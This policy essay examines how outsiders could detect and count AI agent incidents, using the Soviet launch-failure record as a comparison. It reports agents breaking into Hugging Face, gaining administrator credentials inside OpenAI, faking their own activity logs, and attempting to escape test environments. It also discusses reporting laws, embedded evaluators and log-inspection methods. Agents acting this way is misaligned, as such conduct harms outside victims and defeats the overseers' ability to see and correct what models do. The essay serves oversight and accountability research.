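Many bad chatbot answers do not lead to a complaint, even though a user harmed by a chatbot normally has a copy of the conversation and a reason to complain. In a post on its alignment research blog, OpenAI described a search for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The AI models that reviewed them also found some failures that the users apparently could not have noticed, even with the evidence on their screens. Only OpenAI could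 search everyone's conversations for such evidence.

Intrusions can leave traces in many places. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), the entry for the Hugging Face break-in, records that the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. Researchers from a group called Parse published a technical reconstruction on 25 September, and OpenAI responded that the reconstruction was consistent with activity the company was already investigating.

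Part of the same episode took place inside OpenAI's systems, where no outsider could have seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal services. In a separate test that day, another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Hugging Face's servers could not have recorded any of this, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to describe it.

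Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared what outsiders can learn about released and internal systems. Released systems draw user complaints, news coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use, they wrote in January, "generates no such signals". That is true of ordinary internal use, but six months later agents from an internal test broke into Hugging Face, which detected them within days. An outsider's chance of noticing a failure therefore depends more on whether it reaches someone else's computer than on whether the model is public.

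Theft is probably the hardest of the four to detect. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so even the owner may not notice. An internet provider might record an unusually large transfer, but encryption would hide its contents. The theft would be easiest to detect if the thief sold or published the copy, but a government that wanted the model for itself would do neither. Kwon and Casper expect internal models to attract thieves because they may be more capable than anything on sale. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that companies should have to report a theft even if no harm has followed. Without such a report, outsiders might not learn of the theft until it causes harm.

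### How many events is one swarm?

An exploded rocket counts as one failure, but the Hugging Face break-in can reasonably be counted by incident, by agent or by action. The AI Incident Database lists it under one incident number and one date, 11 July, although the agents were active from 9 to 13 July. One of the reports attached to the entry puts the number of agents at 700, and Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions.

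Even the systems inside a company are hard to tell apart. Kwon and Casper point out that staff can keep retraining an internal model, split it into variants and connect it to other models, without assigning the version numbers that customers expect. If one agent asks a second to run a command and a third hides the result, an observer has to decide whether one system failed or three. Soviet engineers also changed their rockets between flights, but each flight still had a beginning and an end.

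Harm to a chatbot's users is usually easier to divide into separate cases, because each case involves a particular person. But there are many such cases, and many are too small for anyone to record. A theft would be a single event, but the thief might carry it out over months in small transfers that look unrelated.

### A test question in place of a launch window

Outsiders can sometimes work out what agents were trying to do, at least when the agents are taking a public test. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. On 17 June, agents had used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude hacking attempt, which failed.

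Codes in the requests corresponded to the 2017–18 school year, victims of racial bullying, and South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia. DeepSearchQA, a public set of research questions from Google, includes a question about which of those four states had the most school counsellors per victim that year. So somebody was probably grading the agents on whether they could find an obscure fact, and had not asked them to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which pointed to OpenAI.

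Like a launch window, the question was a public fact that explained an otherwise puzzling event, but it did not help in counting the attempts. Soviet engineers could launch to Venus during only about one month in every nineteen and had a limited number of rockets, whereas a company can put the same question to its models thousands of times a day. The 200,000 requests could have come from a few persistent agents or from a very large number of them.

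If agents were working on a company's private tasks, outsiders would have no published question to match to their requests. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. They also could not explain one odd series of requests to the Department of Education without seeing the agents' reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of incident reporting, because public data leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browsing history.

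Cable and colleagues were also lucky that the AI agents chose to go through the Portuguese archive, which recorded them even though nobody had set it up to watch for agents. If the agents had gone straight to the department's website, the only outside record would have been in the department's server logs. The department told the *New York Times* that it had seen no effect on its services, so its staff might have had no reason to check those logs.

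Outside observers can detect some failures themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff had found agents searching the web for exposed access keys and using them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. An observer could leave decoy keys online and record who tries them, as security teams already do to catch human intruders. But a decoy can detect only the agents that come across it, so it cannot detect an agent that stays on its developer's network.

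Traces left outside a company may indicate when it learned of a problem. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits connected to known OpenAI web addresses. The Nightingale researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

### The Soviet Union kept its logs secret too

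Western observers counted many Soviet launch failures, even though the Soviet state controlled its records at least as tightly as any AI company does. Outside observers who tried to count failures the same way at an AI company would miss those that happen inside it.

But the Western count did not depend on Soviet records. Radar could detect a rocket above its horizon, and once the Americans had an infrared satellite, it could detect the heat from rockets that failed below that horizon.

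A better heat sensor would not help detect an agent that misbehaves inside a data centre. The building gives off about the same amount of heat whether or not the agents in it are following their instructions. Misbehaviour shows up in the text the agents write and the commands they run, and if those stay on the company's machines, the evidence may exist only as log entries.

Sometimes even the log is missing, or nobody has read it. Soviet engineers could hardly overlook an exploding rocket and had every reason to find the cause, but an AI company may not realise that anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the messages they saw in May, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. In Theodoro's experiment, a single software outage removed the same actions from two logs. An outside observer with a complete list of the incidents a company knew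 about would still miss those the company had not noticed.

This also limits what historians could check later. The Soviet archives contained the findings of engineers who had investigated each lost rocket. An AI company's archive might contain hundreds of millions of transcripts, if the company had kept them, and a historian would have to find failures that nobody had recognised at the time. Public harm and intrusions would be easier to check, because victims keep their own records and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over some of its records. The best later evidence of a theft might be in the thief's archives.

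### When two honest counts differ

Most launch failures were hard to dispute because the payload either reached orbit or didn't, though some were open to argument, such as the Proton test of March 1967. An AI company has far more freedom in how it classifies a failure. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, staff can record the event as a security incident, a bug in the environment, or an example of misalignment. They can also record it as an ordinary test result, since many tests exist to find out whether an agent will break out.

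Suppose a company runs 200,000 hacking tests. In 3,000 of them the agent tries to leave the test environment, in 40 it succeeds, in five it reaches the open internet, and in one it enters somebody else's system. The company could honestly report 3,000 incidents, or 40, or five, or one, depending on how it defines an incident. A second company with identical models and a narrower definition would look much safer.

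The tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported have this problem. Mills' sources counted steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the steps succeeded. Some incidents came from exercises similar to red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and most had caused no known real-world harm. A count of only the harmful incidents would be far smaller, but the two counts would not contradict each other.

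Laws also have to define which events count. California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed the test behind the Hugging Face break-in to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion arguably does not apply, but they doubt that the break-in meets the rest of the definition, which requires evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Someone has to make these judgements before the event counts, and the developer has most of the facts needed to make them.

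Companies may also select incidents for their novelty. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Once staff have seen an agent misuse a public website several times, they may no longer find it unexpected. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its silence about the German wiki. Arnold and Llerena also want the law to favour information that changes the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and accept that familiar kinds of event may matter less. Selecting for novelty is a sensible way to learn about new dangers, but a poor way to measure how often incidents happen. Reports could become fewer while incidents increased, because the incidents had become routine.

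### Testing a public model thousands of times

Outsiders do have one great advantage over the analysts who followed the Soviet programme, because they can run their own tests. Western analysts could not order another launch of a Soviet rocket, but anyone with an account can give a public model the same task a thousand times, change one sentence and try again.

If a model fails in *k* of *n* runs, its estimated failure rate is *k/n*, and the standard error is:

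√(p(1 − p)/n), where p = k/n

A chatbot that fails in 15 of 1,000 runs has an estimated failure rate of 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The four-stage Proton failed in nine of its first 13 flights, or 69%, with a standard error of about 13 points. By this measure, outsiders can estimate a chatbot's failure rate much more precisely than the CIA could estimate a rocket's.

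What they measure, however, is the model's tendency to fail in the situation they have set up. The number of incidents also depends on how often that situation occurs:

incidents = (uses in situation 1 × failure rate in situation 1) + (uses in situation 2 × failure rate in situation 2) + …

Testers can estimate failure rates for the situations they think of, but they do not know how often those situations arise in real use. Mills reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that the model could not complete those tasks without escaping. At the 1.5% rate, the model would attempt about 150 escapes per million real tasks if one task in 100 were like those in the tests, but only one or two if one in 10,000 were.

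Mills' sources said that even a small percentage of hundreds of thousands or more test runs can amount to tens of thousands of incidents. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5% figure can't simply be applied to all of those runs, because most of them presumably gave the model a legitimate way to finish.

Many tests are deliberately unrepresentative. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how researchers test what a model might do under pressure. They give it a goal and then introduce conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to escape oversight. Ordinary office work may seldom create such pressure, although the agents that probed the Department of Education's website were apparently just looking up school statistics.

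Rare failures are hard to find this way. In Anthropic's first review, about one test run in 23,500 involved a break-in. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare. The tester would also need to recreate the conditions, including an internet connection that the test's designers had not intended.

The largest gap is that outsiders can't test models a company has not released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Even after a release, the public version may behave differently from the one staff used. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any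 request. For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking, so an outsider who tried the same tasks on a public model would have been testing the filters as well as the model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information, even though a model can cause harm without being available to customers. One exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluators test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. But those companies agreed to take part, so METR was an invited inspector rather than an outside observer.

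### Could outsiders count the attempts?

Data centres are too large to hide. Satellite photographs show the buildings, the cooling equipment and often the electrical substations, from which an analyst can estimate how much power a site could use. In principle, that could lead to a rough number of agent runs:

N = E × s / e

Here E is the energy the site uses in a month, s is the share that goes to agents working inside the company, and e is the energy needed for one run. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 72 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. A run can last for minutes or days, so e could vary widely. If s is between 5% and 30% and e is between 0.1 and 10 kilowatt-hours, the site could have handled between 360,000 and 216 million runs.

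The values for s and e are invented, but better photographs would not narrow the 600-fold range. The calculation already assumes that the analyst knows the site's energy use exactly, so the range comes entirely from not knowing how the company uses its computers. An analyst would face the same problem estimating the number of Soviet launches from kerosene deliveries to Tyuratam without knowing how much each rocket burned. In practice, a site may also serve several customers, and a developer may rent computers at many sites.

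Public usage figures are more helpful, but they mostly describe public products. OpenAI's weekly user figures made it possible to estimate how often chatbots mishandled conversations about suicide. For internal use, outsiders have only scattered remarks. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. That implies very heavy use, but nobody can convert that percentage into a number of runs.

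Researchers have begun to specify what companies should publish about internal use. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described internal deployment as having no governance at all and called for selective transparency towards outsiders. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) listed questions for developers. One is how long models usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and the answer would narrow the range for e. Another is what proportion of the company's internal computing for running models goes to its internally deployed ones, averaged over a month.

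Neither answer would give the number of runs, because the first is a typical length and the second is a proportion of an unpublished total. Companies also have reasons to resist. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that figures on computing could alert competitors to a new model long before its release. They suggest publishing rough or rescaled figures and giving the details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

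The definition of internal use affects this total as well. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also include models that are on sale if they do sensitive work for the developer, such as AI research or producing training data. A public Claude model that helps to train its successor adds to the number of attempts only under the broader definition. A company could therefore halve its apparent failure rate by counting twice as many runs, even if the number of failures stayed the same.

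## Legal reports, inspectors and staff as checks on company records

Incidents that stay on a developer's own computers become known only if somebody who can read its records reports them. That could be the developer itself, acting under one of several new laws, or an inspector, an employee or a court. Each of these sources has revealed some information about AI companies, but none has yet produced a count of incidents.

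### Which incidents the law covers

By early December 2026 only California's law and the European Union's rules were in force.

| Law | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
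| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In Illinois, the 72-hour limit starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, gives the same limit for New York and says that Illinois developers have only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028.

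The three states' shared definition of a "critical safety incident" has four categories. Three require actual harm, which can be death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer.

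Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside all four. It had injured nobody, so only deception could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they might just have been trying to finish the task by any available means. Public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The evidence of concealment became stronger in late August, when investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, also concludes that the break-in was probably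 below the thresholds of all three state laws. Only California's law was in force at the time.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta declined to sign, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights, so it fits the 2026 break-ins better than anything in the state laws. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype.

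None of these laws requires an authority to publish individual reports, and California exempts them from its public records law. The reports may also contain little. California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Large developers in Illinois will also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Because those summaries will describe risks, they may not mention particular incidents.

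No authority seems to have published the number of reports it has received. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A total of zero in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that companies had broken the law or that they had obeyed it and no incident had met the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

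### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, developers largely set the terms of outside reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report Anthropic wrote about itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced broader terms for a METR team. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has "employee-like access" and publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

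In its first assessment under this closer access, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and did not try to count incidents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Its list of the data they reviewed covers benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI usage, but not incident logs.

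Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but had to trust METR's interpretation of it, much as readers of Webb's 1962 list had to trust the American government.

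How far to trust METR is in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Gyges is right about the revocable authority. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR was not paid for the work, and it challenged the company on one important point, saying that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

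Amodei pledged in September that evaluators would "report incidents". METR's published work on the speed of development does not show whether evaluators need Anthropic's agreement to do so.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

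| Assessor | What it will examine | Records it may see | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Monitoring records and samples of the models' work from that run | The first phase covers no other run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Training records, monitoring systems and behaviour they have flagged | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say |
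| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and many transcripts of past runs | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The monitoring records METR can access are the closest thing to an incident log, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo Research will also assess whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work on this and related subjects for four months. Neither agreement appears to cover every incident at the company.

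Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access in its six-week project is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more records, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. Transluce's public report will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted copy. That committee may learn of failures in internal-only models that the public report has to leave out.

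Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

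Even limited access during development may be more useful than testing finished products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

### Proposals for compulsory audits

When a company chooses its own assessor, the assessment can omit whatever the company keeps out of scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders verify frontier AI developers' safety claims using deep access to private information. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The 2026 arrangements are probably nearer the lower end, because they are short and OpenAI controls much of what its assessors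 can see.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so an auditor would have reason to look for unreported ones, but not for the many events below the reporting threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, the level at which the law begins to define a developer as large.

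Law firms disagree about how much of the audit the developer must disclose. Skadden says the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send the report to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish only a high-level summary and give the state the report on request. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

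SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but this is his own interpretation, since no court or regulator ever applied the bill.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. The delay makes sense for an open security hole, but an auditor could still tell the state that an incident had occurred without revealing the method.

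### Employees, subpoenas and court orders

Staff can reveal incidents that their employer has classified as something else or decided not to investigate. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes stronger protections for employees who report AI safety violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law adds duties on internal whistleblower reporting.

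These protections depend on whom the employee tells. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says that California law protects disclosures to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company, but generally not to private groups or the press. If the people who revealed Meta's break-in to a reporter were employees in California, they probably took a legal risk.

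A dispute at OpenAI prompted Bullock's comment. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak says he was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has established publicly that the information concerned an undisclosed incident, and some of it reportedly described OpenAI's infrastructure.

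In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that there had been a "significant breach of trust" and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns. Whichever side is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an inspector that an incident is missing from the company's records.

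A government can also subpoena internal records that no victim has seen, although investigators still have to know what to ask for. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models.

In November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted the conversations as evidence in a copyright case, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A court could order a similar sample in a case about harm from agents. But Wang's order came about two years after the newspaper sued in December 2023, and a lawsuit needs a claimant who already suspects harm.

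### How an authority could test a report

An authority could check a developer's reported incident count for the year in four ways, each suited to finding a different kind of omission.

| Check | Omission it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with outside cases | An incident that a victim, researcher or journalist knows about | Incidents that left no outside trace |
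| Read a random sample of logs | Fairly common failures that staff overlooked or thought harmless | Rare failures, and runs missing from the logs |
| Require numbered records | Entries that someone deleted or the software lost | Actions that never received a number |
| Interview staff | Incidents that staff noticed but the company did not report | Incidents that nobody noticed |

The authority should collect the outside cases without showing them to the company, and obtain the company's report before comparing the two, so that the company cannot add just those cases. Some cases could come from the system that Illinois must set up for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Others could come from victims whom developers have notified. Nolan reports that OpenAI has alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned agent activity. A list of those alerts could reveal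 incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged privately but left out of a report, though not incidents it had failed to detect. As the completeness formula showed, good coverage of outside cases does not prove good coverage of internal ones.

A random sample can find internal failures, but it has to be large. Let q be the share of runs that contain an unreported incident. The chance that a sample of n runs contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

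q ≈ 3 / n

If an inspector reads 3,000 of a company's 10 million runs and finds no incidents, up to about one run in 1,000, or 10,000 in total, could still contain one. The inspector can set a tighter limit for risky work by concentrating on it. If 50,000 of the runs were hacking tests and all 3,000 came from that group, finding no incidents would mean that up to about 50 of the tests could still contain one. The inspector would need a separate sample to check the other 9.95 million runs.

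The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident. If an AI reviewer catches only half, each limit doubles. An inspector could measure the share it catches by mixing transcripts of known incidents into the sample and counting how many it finds. The known incidents should include unusual ones, since Anthropic's monitors for reckless behaviour would have missed the PyPI case.

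The inspector has to choose the runs from a complete list. They can check the list by comparing the computing time used by the logged runs with the total the data centre recorded. If the total is 1 million chip-hours and the logged runs account for 940,000, the other 6% went to something outside the log. That may have been maintenance or ordinary customer traffic, but the company would have to show this.

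Numbering can reveal gaps in a log, as Theodoro's experiment did, but agents must not be able to write the numbers themselves. The agents that faked parts of their activity logs at OpenAI show why. A company can also make later changes detectable by linking each record to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's fingerprint, and H is a function that turns them into a new fingerprint, a short string of characters. Changing one record changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends the authority its latest fingerprint each day, it cannot secretly delete or alter the previous day's records. The fingerprint does not reveal the records' contents. This method would not detect a false entry that an agent wrote before the system made the fingerprint.

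Interviews help an inspector find out what the company knew. A search for unauthorised logins might have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May, but the team that saw them would probably have mentioned them if asked. The inspector could ask several employees separately to list the year's incidents, then check whether each one appears in the company's report. The interviews would work best if the inspector chose the employees and the company did not learn who said what. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo much less freedom than that.

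A second inspector should be able to repeat a log inspection. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The first inspector would need to record how they drew the sample and which rules they used to decide whether a transcript contained an incident.

### Costs, secrecy and the incentive not to look

A duty to report incidents could discourage companies from searching for them. The Illinois deadline starts when a developer learns the relevant facts, so a developer that learns nothing has no deadline. Anthropic found its January incident because it kept looking after its first review, and a company worried about penalties might have stopped earlier. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger if a duty applies only to companies that carry out risk assessments and sets no minimum standard for those assessments.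 They propose minimum requirements and anonymised or combined reports, so that the law does not punish companies for finding problems. Random inspections would also help, because a company that had not searched would risk an inspector finding the incident first.

Inspections take skilled people and computing time, and few developers could copy Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. But METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took only about 28 person-weeks. An inspection of incident logs might take several times as much work, but that would still be a small expense for a company with revenues above $500 million. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, which would reduce the work of reporting. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

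Confidentiality is a harder problem. Logs can contain customers' data, security flaws and details of unreleased models, and a government database of them would attract thieves. Inspectors could avoid that by reading the logs on the company's premises and taking away only the counts. But if the company also controls redactions, outsiders may lose the evidence they need to judge those counts. Transluce will give the unredacted copy to a board committee, which partly addresses this, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. A regulator could receive the same copy under a duty to keep it secret. Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the agency that receives them may lack the authority to act.

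A broader law might also produce many reports of little value. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Officials might learn less from a thousand one-paragraph summaries than from ten full investigations. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports for a wide range of events, keep the heavier duties for serious ones, and give officials the power to demand details. They would also let a regulator adjust the categories as some kinds of incident become familiar. To measure a trend, analysts would need the date of each change and counts under both the old and new definitions.
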